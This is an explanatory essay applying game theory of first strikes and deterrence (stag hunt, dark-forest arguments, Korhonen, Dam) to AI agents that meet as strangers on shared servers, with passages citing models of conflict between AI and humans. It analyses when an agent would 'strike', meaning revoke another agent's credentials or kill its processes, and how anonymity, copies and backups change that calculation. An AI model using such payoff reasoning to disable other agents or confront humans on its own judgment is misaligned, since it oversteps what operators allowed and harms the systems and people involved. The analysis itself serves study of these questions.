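# Cooperation and deterrence between AI agents of unknown origin when one sighting implies many unseen agents

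## When two agents cannot judge each other's intentions

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has long been applied to strangers who can harm each other. The usual examples are rival states, and more recently philosophers have applied the same reasoning to contact between civilisations on different planets. AI agents, programs that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, face the same problem because two of them can meet on a shared computer system with no reliable way for either to find out what the other is.

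Suppose an AI agent maintains the servers of a small company and finds a second agent working on the same machines, with valid credentials, reading the same files. The stranger could belong to a contractor, another department or a thief, or it could be a forgotten copy of the first agent. The first agent can't tell which from the logs. It can revoke the stranger's credentials and kill its processes, go quiet, keep watching, or send a message. If the stranger has noticed the first agent, it faces the same choice.

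An agent's provenance is who made it and who runs it. Its type, in game theory, is what it wants, expressed as the value it puts on each possible outcome. Provenance may not reveal type, because a thief may have hijacked an agent from a respectable maker, and an agent of obscure origin may be harmless. An agent of unknown provenance is one whose maker, operator and goals the observer cannot establish. A first strike is an attack meant to disable the other agent before it can act, and restraint means not striking an agent one has detected. Deterrence prevents an attack by making the would-be attacker expect a worse outcome from attacking than from holding back.

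### The basic game

Strip the encounter down to two choices, made at the same moment, with these payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to agent A, the second to agent B):

| | B restrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents do best under mutual restraint, which gives each of them 4. Striking a peaceful stranger gives only 3, so neither agent gains from aggression itself. But an agent that holds back while the other strikes gets nothing.

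Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B restrains. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from striking, so restraint is better only when *p* is above 2/3. An agent that knows nothing about the stranger and assigns even odds expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from a strike, so it strikes. Game theorists call the better reply to even odds risk-dominant. Here striking is risk-dominant, although both agents prefer peace.

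The game has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides hold back if they expect restraint from each other, and both strike if they expect an attack. Many authors call this game a stag hunt or assurance game. The Hobbesian trap is the slide into mutual attack between parties who would both prefer peace.

Some agents may strike whatever the other side does, and their proportion is the hostile share, π. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) derives the largest hostile share at which ordinary players can still hold back. With the payoffs above, its formula gives one third. Above that level, mutual striking is the only equilibrium. Below it, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual striking is still an equilibrium.

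In another version of the game, the players move in turn. If the second mover sees the first move correctly, restraint is worthwhile for the first mover up to a hostile share of one half, because an ordinary partner will answer restraint with restraint and a strike with a strike. Mistakes reduce this advantage, and once the second mover misreads restraint as a strike more than a quarter of the time, taking turns is less favourable to peace than moving simultaneously. These results assume that the target of a strike can still strike back. If a strike disables its target, the first mover can get a certain payoff of 3 by striking, and restraint is worthwhile only at a hostile share below one quarter.

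### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

If an agent that strikes a restrained partner gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it takes over the victim's computing resources, striking yields 2 + 3*p* and restraint yields 4*p*. Striking is then better at every possible value of *p*, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side strikes even if it is certain that the other is peaceful, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

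The two games end equally badly but call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, information about the stranger is valuable because the danger ends once an agent's confidence rises above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, such information is useless and only changing the payoffs helps, for instance by punishing strikes. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model conflict between humans and AIs under present law as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower or destroy the other permanently. They propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. Two AI agents may not face the same payoffs as humans and AIs, since an agent that only wants to finish its task may gain nothing from destroying a harmless neighbour.

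Thomas Hobbes's text fits the prisoner's dilemma poorly, though much of the philosophical literature has read him through it. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asks how people would live with no common power over them. He starts from a rough equality, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Distrust matters most here. A person who cannot be sure of his neighbours has no more reasonable way to secure himself than "anticipation", meaning mastering others before they become able to endanger him. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, those who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by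 defence alone.

Schaefer and Sohn (2021) point out in *Unravelling into war* that the prisoner's dilemma, which John Rawls and David Gauthier both used to model Hobbes's argument, does not fit the preferences of people content with modest bounds. The model also leaves out fear, since its players would attack even someone they knew to be a pacifist. And it gives everyone the same preferences, whereas Hobbes describes modest people living among domineering ones.

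Schaefer and Sohn are not satisfied with the simple stag hunt either. Peace is one of its equilibria, so it cannot show that war must come, which is what Hobbes set out to prove. Players who could talk or move in turn might also reach peace. They argue that a faithful model needs several types of player, uncertainty about who is which type, and war as the only equilibrium. Six decades earlier, Thomas Schelling, an economist working on nuclear strategy, had taken up the question of whether any model meets these requirements.

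### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (RAND, 1958) asks whether small initial probabilities of attack grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side fears the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

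In Schelling's first model, surprisingly, the fear does not compound. He gave joint peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. (Rescaled, this is the table above with the victim receiving 1 instead of 0, which lowers the confidence that restraint requires from 2/3 to 1/2.) He then gave each player a known chance of attacking when he should not, through madness, error or accident. With a chance of 20 per cent on each side, choosing restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so two rational players choose restraint. If one player's chance rises to 80 per cent, both attack at once. Either the basic danger is already enough to make someone attack, or both players can see that it is not and have no further reason for alarm.

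He could reproduce the spiral only by changing what drives the players. If each man becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, and more frightened as the other looks more nervous, the danger does escalate, but those players have stopped calculating. Players who do calculate can behave similarly if their warning system is unreliable. A software agent whose intrusion detector sometimes mistakes a routine scan for an attack is in much the same position.

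Schelling assumed that both sides know the basic probabilities. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption, and the multiplier reappears. In the model, each player knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but only the range from which the other's cost is drawn. Arming against an unarmed opponent brings a small gain, and staying unarmed against an armed one brings a loss, *d*. Players whose cost is smaller than the gain arm whatever the other does. The model concerns weapons programmes, but Baliga and Sjöström accept that "arm" can also be read as "attack".

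Suppose, for illustration, that players' costs of striking are spread evenly between 0 and 8, that striking a peaceful stranger gains 0.4, and that being struck while holding back loses 10. The 5 per cent of players with costs below 0.4 will strike even a peaceful stranger. A player with a cost of 0.8 would leave a peaceful stranger alone, but holding back carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.5. Striking has an expected loss of only 0.42, which is the cost of 0.8 less a 95 per cent chance of gaining 0.4. This player therefore strikes, as does everyone with a cost up to 0.88, or 11 per cent of the population. The chance of meeting a hostile player is now 11 per cent, which leads players with somewhat higher costs to strike too. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise the hostile share to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone.

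The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every cost in the range, where *F*(*c*) is the share of players with a cost of *c* or less. If this holds, universal arming is the only equilibrium, however rare the truly hostile types are. This comes close to what Schaefer and Sohn require of a model of Hobbes, and it is much more pessimistic than the one-third threshold of the two-type game.

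This result is also more fragile than it looks. *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), by the same two economists, covers the case where some players would rather take the loss than strike. Extending the range of costs in the example to 12 makes one player in six of this kind, and raising the gain to 0.6 keeps the hostile share at 5 per cent. The spread then stops at 23 per cent of players. It may not start if nearly everyone's costs lie close together, and the 2004 paper shows that it cannot if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Two agents of unknown origin plausibly have the wide, mutual uncertainty that the spread requires, which is why the model deserves attention here, but the mathematics cannot establish how types are distributed.

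Baliga and Sjöström assume that the players' types are independent. This assumption fits AI agents poorly, because two agents that run on the same underlying model would probably resemble each other. Similar agents may still strike each other. In earlier work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, where types are very highly correlated and each player sees the payoffs with a little noise, players choose the risk-dominant action, which is to strike under the payoffs in the table above.

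Talk can help prevent conflict, even though every player has a motive to claim to be peaceful, since each wants the other to hold back whatever it plans itself. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages still carry information. The most hostile and the most peaceful players send a conciliatory message, while those in the middle send an aggressive one because they care most about knowing what the other will do. Two aggressive messages lead to peace, since they reveal that neither sender is a type that would attack whatever the other did. One message of each kind leads to conflict. After two conciliatory messages, peaceful players hold back, and occasionally a hostile player attacks one of them. If hostile types are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of conflict from certainty to almost zero.

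The result no longer holds when striking first brings a large advantage. The game is then probably a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström say the problem becomes one of deterrence. This matters for software agents because an agent that can lock another out of a system in one step may have such an advantage.

### From civilisations to software

The argument that unseen agents change this game comes from the debate about extraterrestrial contact. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) applied the Hobbesian trap to contact with another civilisation. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) replied that one nearby civilisation would suggest many unobserved ones, which may give both sides a reason to expect restraint. Neither paper is about AI, and software agents differ from civilisations in at least four ways that affect the payoffs or what an agent can learn.

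- Communication is fast. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online formalisation of the idea in Liu Cixin's novels that civilisations hide and destroy whatever they detect, lists the delay imposed by the speed of light among its conditions. Long delays make repeated dealings rare, and with them the prospect of later retaliation that can keep both sides peaceful. Agents on a network can exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one. They can also strike that quickly.

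- Software can copy itself. A strike that removes one instance may leave others running, so the striker's 3 is no longer safe. If surviving copies hit back and reduce it to 2, the confidence that restraint requires drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

- Backups make destruction reversible. A victim that can restore itself loses less, and raising its payoff from 0 to 1 also brings the threshold down to 1/2. But the attacker may have backups too. If these raise the payoff from mutual striking from 2 to 3, with the rest of the table unchanged, the threshold climbs to 3/4.

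- Identities are cheap. A civilisation cannot easily pass itself off as a different one, whereas an operator can give one agent a hundred accounts, or abandon an account after an attack and return under a new name. A clean record then says little about an agent's type, and a hundred accounts on a system may belong to a single agent.

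## The case for expecting a first strike

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect trouble when two civilisations find each other, mainly because they think neither could work out what the other's messages mean. Supporters of Active SETI, the project of sending messages to the stars (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), assume that a recipient could. On the theory of language Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis adopt, words get their meaning from the way speakers use them in a context, so a recipient cannot work out the meaning from the signal alone.

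A person can learn a completely unknown language, which philosophers call radical translation, but only by interacting with its speakers. In W. V. Quine's example, a linguist hears a villager say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can try the word on the next rabbit and watch the reaction. A radio message from a planet a hundred light years away comes with no shared surroundings to link its words to, and the answer to any question takes two centuries to arrive. Two civilisations could therefore exchange signals for a very long time without either being able to tell the other that it means no harm. A civilisation with only its fear to guide it tends to make the risk-dominant choice, which here is to strike. For this reason Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis treat the location of another civilisation as an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread.

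Most of the linguistic argument does not apply to AI agents, because agents built on language models have learned from the same human languages and can ask each other as many questions as they like. But a thief's agent can write "I am only here to run the backup" as easily as a contractor's can. Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* builds its model on this problem, assuming that a friendly message does not change the probability that a stranger is hostile, because hostile and peaceful agents would send the same one. Baliga and Sjöström's result shows that this assumption is too strong as a general claim about talk. Signals that require a sacrifice from the sender can also carry more information than those that require none. Still, an agent that cannot check a message has little reason to reduce its defenses because of it.

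Steven Firth has objected that strangers would know more about each other than the trap assumes. As Koberlein (2023) summarises the argument in *Place Your Bets*, any civilisation we met would have evolved under the same physics as ours and could hardly have developed its technology without much cooperation. Both sides would also see how much they could gain from contact, and Firth thinks they should weigh those rewards as well as guard against the worst. Technology is weak evidence of good intentions, since Europeans cooperated very effectively with one another while colonising other peoples. The point about rewards is stronger, and it makes a measurable difference when the choice is quantified.

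### How much fear is enough

In Ou's model, two civilisations have located each other and each must strike or wait. Strike success, *q*, is the probability that a strike disables its target. *M* is the loss from being destroyed, and *K* is the loss from making a strike. The feared strike probability, *r*, is the probability an agent assigns to an attack by the other side.

An agent that waits loses *M* if the other side strikes and the strike works, so its expected loss is *rqM*. An agent that strikes runs a different risk. With probability 1 − *q* the strike fails, the target learns who attacked it, and its return strike works with probability *q*. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*qM*, plus *K*. Striking is therefore better when

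*rqM* > (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*

or, after dividing both sides by *qM*, when

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

If *K* is tiny compared with *M*, an agent does better to strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above about 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that its strike works. If its strikes work 80 per cent of the time, that threshold is about 20 per cent. If they work only 30 per cent of the time, it is about 70 per cent.

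In this model, a slight fear doesn't justify a strike even when survival is at stake, because a failed strike also endangers it. However large *M* becomes, the threshold for striking never falls below 1 − *q*.

The hostile share, π, determines which outcomes are stable. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents always strike and that *K* is negligible. An agent that thinks ordinary agents are as likely to strike as not then faces an attack with probability 0.55, which is the hostile 10 per cent plus half of the other 90. Striking is risk-dominant if 1 − *q* is below 0.55.

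| Strike success | Stable outcomes among ordinary agents | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | All restrain, or all strike | Restraint |
| 45% to 90% | All restrain, or all strike | Strike |
| Above 90% | All strike | Strike |

The pessimistic conclusion holds only if strikes succeed about half the time or more. Even then, peace remains a stable outcome over most of that range, although it is the riskier choice.

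The model favours the striker by assuming that its blow always lands first, so its expected loss does not depend on *r*. This assumption matters a great deal for software, because two agents that notice each other at the same moment cannot count on it. If each has an even chance of landing the first blow and each strikes at most once, the threshold becomes (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*/2), which at 80 per cent success is one third instead of one fifth. If neither blow can arrive in time to stop the other, striking protects nobody, and waiting is better however much an agent fears attack.

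The model also gives almost no weight to gains from peace, and here Firth's point about rewards has some force. Suppose *M* is 100 and an agent gains 20 when neither side strikes. At *q* = 0.8, waiting is worth 20(1 − *r*) − 80*r* and striking is worth −16. The gain therefore raises the value of *r* above which striking is better from 0.2 to 0.36. Two agents that could share a job may well be in this position.

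The threshold also assumes that each side has found the other. An agent that has seen a stranger without being noticed has less to fear, which is why striking died out in one of Ou's simulations even though the formula favoured it.

### Fear of the other side's fear

In Liu Cixin's novels, fear grows through what he calls the chain of suspicion, in which I fear you, I fear that you fear me, and I fear that you fear that I fear you.

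An earlier version of *Dark Forest Theory* used a simple recurrence to show that the chain ends in certainty of attack. If 10 per cent of civilisations are hostile, and peaceful ones strike with a probability equal to the chance they see of being attacked, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent plus 10 per cent of the remaining 90, or 19 per cent. Applying the rule again gives 27 per cent, then 34, and the total approaches 100. The same happens with any hostile share above zero.

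Ou corrected this in September 2026. The algebra is right, but the argument assumes its conclusion by having peaceful civilisations strike with a probability equal to their fear. That assumption holds only if their thresholds, the levels of fear at which they strike, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that some attack when they are hardly afraid. The novels' premises don't require that. If all peaceful civilisations are alike and strikes work 80 per cent of the time, each has a threshold of 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of civilisations are hostile, none of the peaceful ones is afraid enough to strike, and because they can all work this out, fear stays at 10 per cent. If 25 per cent are hostile, the peaceful ones all strike at once. Schelling found the same all-or-nothing pattern in his first model.

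The chain can still run when agents differ, as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents are hostile, and that strikes work 95 per cent of the time for a fifth of the ordinary agents and 80 per cent of the time for the rest. The better-armed fifth have a threshold of only 5 per cent, so they strike immediately and raise the chance of an attack to 28 per cent. This exceeds the others' threshold of 20 per cent, so they strike too. If the others' strikes worked only 60 per cent of the time, their threshold would be 40 per cent and they would not strike, so the chance of an attack would stay at 28 per cent.

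Software agents on an open network probably differ widely in what they can do to each other. If so, a few very capable attackers could make all the other agents more dangerous, including those they never touch.

### A stranger that may grow stronger

An agent may also fear that a harmless stranger will become dangerous. Ou includes this risk in the hostile share, π = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − γ), where *p* is the probability that the stranger is hostile now and γ is the probability that a peaceful stranger turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check. If *p* is 5 per cent and γ is 10 per cent, π is 14.5 per cent. With strikes that work 90 per cent of the time, the threshold for striking first is 10 per cent, which π exceeds only because it includes the risk of future growth.

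In the formula, any civilisation that becomes able to destroy another is assumed to be willing to do it. Ou acknowledges that this assumption is a reading of the novels and does not follow from rapid technological growth. It is questionable for AI agents too, although their abilities can change quickly. An operator can give an agent a stronger model or new credentials between one message and the next.

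American planners reasoned this way early in the Cold War. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland, as Korhonen recounts in *MAD with Aliens?* (2013). The planners argued that if war had some chance of breaking out, it eventually would, and that it would be more destructive the later it came.

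Korhonen calls this logic mathematically sound, but it fails if the yearly risk of war falls fast enough. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the chance of war within a century is about 87 per cent. If the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and halves every decade, the chance of war ever happening is about one in three. A planner who expects relations to settle down therefore has much less reason to strike early.

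*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates the problem of the rising rival. The paper is motivated by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's work and is also about civilisations, although the players are computer programs that plan.

Two civilisations sit at random points on a square. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which grows along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and attack. At every step, one of them, chosen at random, may attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds and sends it back to the start of its development, while an attack on a stronger one fails. The two cannot communicate, and each gets only a noisy reading of the other's technology, which the other can lower by hiding.

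Being destroyed has a reward of −1. Kuusela and Roy varied the reward for attacking from −0.2 to 0.1, mainly to represent how much the attacker minds destroying others. They call a civilisation with an attack reward of 0 "selfish" and one with −0.1 "weakly universalist", meaning that it gives some value to the other's survival.

The civilisations plan several steps ahead, and each models how the other decides. At reasoning level 1, a civilisation assumes the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes the other reasons at level 1, so it has beliefs about the other's beliefs.

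In runs of a hundred steps, attacks made up roughly half of all actions when the attack reward was above zero, because the stronger civilisation attacked the weaker one on almost every turn it had. When the reward was negative, attacks were rare. The more informative experiments recorded a strong civilisation's best move when a weaker rival might overtake it.

| Situation | Strong civilisation at level 1 | Strong civilisation at level 2 |
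|---|---|---|
| Attacking is free for both sides | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| Attacking costs both sides 0.1, and both know this | Attacks more often as it grows surer that the rival will overtake it | Never attacks |
| Attacking costs both sides 0.1, but each sees a 50% chance that it is free for the other | Not tested | Attacks in up to about 23% of cases |

A level-2 civilisation holds back because it expects its rival to dislike attacking and to gain nothing by attacking a neighbour too weak to threaten it. A level-1 civilisation, by contrast, thinks its rival acts at random and so might destroy it for no reason after becoming stronger.

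Doubt about the rival's motives brought some of the attacks back. They occurred in 14 to 23 per cent of cases when the strong civilisation gave the highest probability to being overtaken, and in 6 per cent or fewer otherwise. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points either way, so even the highest figure is compatible with zero. A real effect is likely, because several results were well above zero and the same test without doubt produced no attacks, but its size is very uncertain. The weaker side changed more clearly, hiding in 31 to 50 per cent of cases under doubt, against at most 8 per cent when both sides knew that attacking was costly.

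The paper's title overstates how much higher-order reasoning contributes to attacks. Where the two levels can be compared, deeper reasoning reduced attacks or left them unchanged. Uncertainty about intentions is what increased them, and Kuusela and Roy had no level-1 result to compare with that finding, since a level-1 civilisation has no model of the other's motives to be uncertain about. This is mildly encouraging for AI agents. An agent that can model a stranger's reasons has less cause to attack than one that treats the stranger as a random hazard, if it has a fair idea of what the stranger wants.

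Attacks on weaker targets never fail in the simulation, which also removes one of the main reasons for restraint. In Ou's formula, *q* is then 1 and the threshold shrinks to *K*/*M*. Because attacks also use no resources, the threshold is zero, so the strong civilisation always struck, as expected. Kuusela and Roy describe certain destruction as a special case, and contrast it with Korhonen's view that an attacker would have to consider the risk of failure.

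### When the first strike fails

A target may become stronger than its attacker while the attack crosses interstellar space, or survivors may take revenge. Korhonen thinks these uncertainties would deter civilisations from striking first. Attacks between software agents do not involve this long journey, but survivors are a more serious problem because the agents can copy themselves.

Suppose a strike disables each copy of an agent with probability 0.8, and one surviving copy is enough to strike back. If there are three copies and each fails independently, the attacker disables all of them only 51 per cent of the time, and the threshold for striking rises from 0.2 to 0.49. With ten copies, the attacker succeeds 11 per cent of the time and the threshold is 0.89. However, copies that depend on the same password or server may all fail together, in which case the extra copies add little protection.

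Backups that only restore a victim reduce *M*. If an agent would lose something significant by striking, being able to recover from an attack in a minute gives it less reason to strike first. At *q* = 0.8 and *K* = 1, reducing *M* from 100 to 10 raises the threshold from about 0.21 to 0.33. When *K* is negligible, *M* has no effect on the threshold, even if both sides have good backups.

Higher stakes do not always deter, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff in which waiting is almost perfectly safe. A first strike is worthwhile only if its prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*, where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *q* is the chance that the strike works. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must exceed about 26 when *q* is 80 per cent and about 237 when it is 30 per cent. Doubling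 *D* nearly doubles both figures. In Ou's model a larger *M* has no such effect, since an agent can lose *M* by waiting as well as by striking. Higher stakes therefore restrain agents that feel safe waiting, and two agents of unknown origin may not.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. According to the paper, deterrence fails in this race because a developer that obtained an AGI aligned with its own aims would dominate everyone else so completely that nobody could retaliate.

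*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about an AGI facing human authorities. The encounter can have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium. But if the AGI would gain or break even from confrontation, the humans do best to pre-empt it whatever they expect it to do, and the AGI then has no reason to cooperate. Both analyses are about AI, but neither covers two agents that meet as strangers. Their conclusions depend on one side being able to win outright, which an ordinary agent on a shared server usually cannot do.

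### Retaliation against the wrong party

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, argues that retaliation would not deter anyone in space. Nuclear weapons made a first strike tempting because they could devastate a country and could arrive from many directions at once, with little warning and no real defence. Mutually assured destruction removed that temptation by guaranteeing retaliation. Gwern thinks all of these reasons to strike first are stronger in space. An attacker could push an asteroid or a small moon towards a planet at enormous speed, and the defenders might not see it until just before it hit.

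A victim could still prepare its revenge by keeping a silent fleet in deep space, which would listen for a regular signal from home and set off if the signal stopped. But the fleet would have to know where to go. On Earth, satellites can track a missile back to its launch site, and investigators can use the mix of isotopes in the fallout to identify the country that made a smuggled bomb. An asteroid from the victim's own solar system carries no comparable evidence of who launched it. In Gwern's nastiest case, one civilisation steals an asteroid from a second and throws it at a third, which then takes revenge on the second.

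Anonymity can make a first strike attractive even to an agent with poor weapons. If a target that survives can identify its attacker only one time in five, the expected punishment for a failed strike falls to a fifth. When *K* is negligible, the strike threshold falls by the same proportion, from 0.7 to 0.14 for strikes that work 30 per cent of the time.

Gwern also lists advantages for the defender. Attacking ships are visible from far away, and a planet can have thicker armour and more cooling water for its lasers than any ship. A network of telescopes with a very large laser would probably defeat any plausible fleet. A guided asteroid is harder to stop, since it can carry its own lasers and only has to survive until it hits. Gwern admits that it is unclear which side would have the advantage, then assumes for the rest of the essay that the attacker does. The claim that first strikes are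 "nigh-guaranteed" is therefore much stronger than the argument for it.

An attacker also needs other suspects to stay anonymous. If two agents know only of each other, one that survives an attack can strike back at the only stranger it has met. Gwern's attacker escapes blame only because the victim believes that someone else could have done it. This part of the case for striking first therefore depends on there being many other parties, some of which may see the attack and object to it.

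A model with two players cannot weigh these effects against each other, and Kuusela and Roy call for work with more than two agents. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike a stranger and found that ten assume a known set of players. The ten include Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's paper and Kuusela and Roy's simulation. Ou's theorem makes the same assumption. Dam applies the question of whether to strike a stranger to any agents that can harm one another without being sure who else is there, including software agents on open networks.

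Dam's main example is set up to favour striking. An agent knows that a stranger will attack it at every later step, and its own strikes work 90 per cent of the time. Over three steps, it can expect to be present for 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam then adds agents that the first agent has not seen, which might attack it, help it or strike the stranger. If the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent, striking is still the better choice, whatever else the agent believes about them. Over two hundred later steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, striking may still be right, but the agent cannot tell without some view of what the unseen agents would do.

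## The case that unseen agents restrain an attacker

An agent that cannot observe the other agents around it still knows that none of them has destroyed it yet. Jebari and Asker base their answer to the Hobbesian trap on this kind of fact.

Suppose astronomers discover another civilisation close to Earth. That would be a strange coincidence if civilisations were rare, so the discovery suggests that many more exist unobserved. Humanity has lived among them without being attacked, so something may prevent such attacks. If humanity and the newly found civilisation both assume that the other is unlikely to attack, neither has a reason to strike first.

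Each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too, and the argument gives it a reason for that confidence without changing the payoffs of the stag hunt. Jebari and Asker describe the unseen civilisations as expanding the game, but Dam points out that the game they analyse still has two players. The unseen civilisations serve only as evidence about how civilisations behave and take no actions in the game.

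Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraint is. In a passage that Dam quotes, they write that both sides can rely on it "regardless of what makes ETIs not attack each other" (ETIs are extraterrestrial intelligences). This makes the argument very general, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the restraint would continue after a new encounter. Neighbours that leave humanity alone because they dislike killing may go on doing so after humanity finds them, but if they have never noticed humanity, the quiet past is no evidence of what they would do after contact.

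The same problem arises for an AI agent that has run for 30 days on a network with 20 unseen agents. It began by thinking it equally likely that they were all harmless or that each would attack it with a probability of 1 per cent a day. If the others know it is there, its survival is excellent evidence that they are harmless, because it would have had only a 0.24 per cent chance of lasting this long on a hostile network. But if there is only a 5 per cent chance that they know, it would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving even on a hostile network, and the probability that the network is hostile drops only from 50 to 49 per cent.

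Any agent that reviews its own history will also find that it survived, because agents that didn't survive can't review theirs. Software agents can partly correct for this survivorship bias, because system logs may record what happened to the others.

The argument is also odd when an agent applies it to itself. If the agent is seriously considering a strike, whatever stops agents from attacking each other has evidently not stopped it from considering one. It may hold back only because it has followed Jebari and Asker's reasoning, and it has no guarantee that the stranger has done the same.

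### What an attacker has to fear

Eleven years earlier, Korhonen had proposed a specific restraint in *MAD with Aliens?*, namely the fear of punishment. To get away with destroying another civilisation, an attacker has to find everything that could hit back, strike it hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilisation that is able and willing to act against the attacker. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

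P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no capable onlooker)

An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each still has an 18.5 per cent chance of being attacked in return. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent.

Korhonen uses nuclear strategy to judge whether an 18.5 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to deter an attacker. One analysis treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as a credible deterrent between the United States and Russia. Even the ten largest American cities held only about 8 per cent of the population, so he estimates that a threat of between 1 and 10 per cent of total loss is sufficient. The 18.5 per cent chance is well above that range.

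He also gives reasons to doubt that an attacker could be 95 per cent sure of anything. If a million civilisations were spread evenly across the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived. The attacker could also misread what it saw. A sixteenth-century galleon captain who reached a modern beach resort and saw only pleasure boats might conclude that he had nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation could also set up a weak-looking decoy to lure out aggressors and destroy them.

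Survivors of an attack are a further danger to the attacker. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors, growing by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 years would require 2 per cent growth, but the difference hardly matters on galactic timescales.

Apart from the long delays, these difficulties also arise on computer networks. An agent may not know where all of a stranger's copies are running. What looks like a simple script may be a small part of a much more capable system. Security teams also set up decoy servers, called honeypots, to attract intruders and record what they do.

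Korhonen's argument connects to Jebari and Asker's through the role of onlookers. Korhonen reasons that if civilisations are far apart, a victim has time to spread out and build defences before an attack arrives. If they are close together, the victim has less time, but many neighbours are probably in a position to see the attack. Finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that civilisations are close together. If that discovery lowered the attacker's confidence that there is no capable onlooker from 95 to 50 per cent, and the other three factors stayed at 95 per cent, the chance of punishment would rise from 18.5 to 57 per cent.

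The formula leaves out the danger of waiting, so Korhonen shows that striking is dangerous but not that it is more dangerous than doing nothing. A civilisation that sees a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed if it does nothing would prefer an 18.5 per cent chance of being destroyed for striking.

### Strikes that strangers can see

Dam starts from the fact that no attacker can be sure it has found everyone, and weighs the benefit of a first strike against the harm from every survivor that learns of it. The attacker could remove a stranger later instead, so the benefit of striking now is only what it gains by not waiting. Even a weak witness can cause harm by warning a powerful agent. Striking more widely doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can't target agents it hasn't found.

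Unseen agents can give an attacker a strong reason not to strike. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some unseen agent will learn of the strike and be able to bring about the attacker's destruction. Suppose also that learning of the strike makes such an agent 40 percentage points more likely to do so, and that the target would have a 5 per cent chance of attacking if the attacker waited. By Dam's formula, the strike is rational only if the added difficulty of removing the target later is worth at least 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 15 per cent, of everything the attacker has to lose.

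In a version of the paper from 22 September 2026, Dam also proves a result about a population of hunters that care only about survival. If a strike is no more likely to go unnoticed by all the hunters the striker has not found than a hiding agent is to go unnoticed by everyone, then any one hunter would do better to hide, so "strike whatever you find" is not an equilibrium. Universal hiding is an equilibrium.

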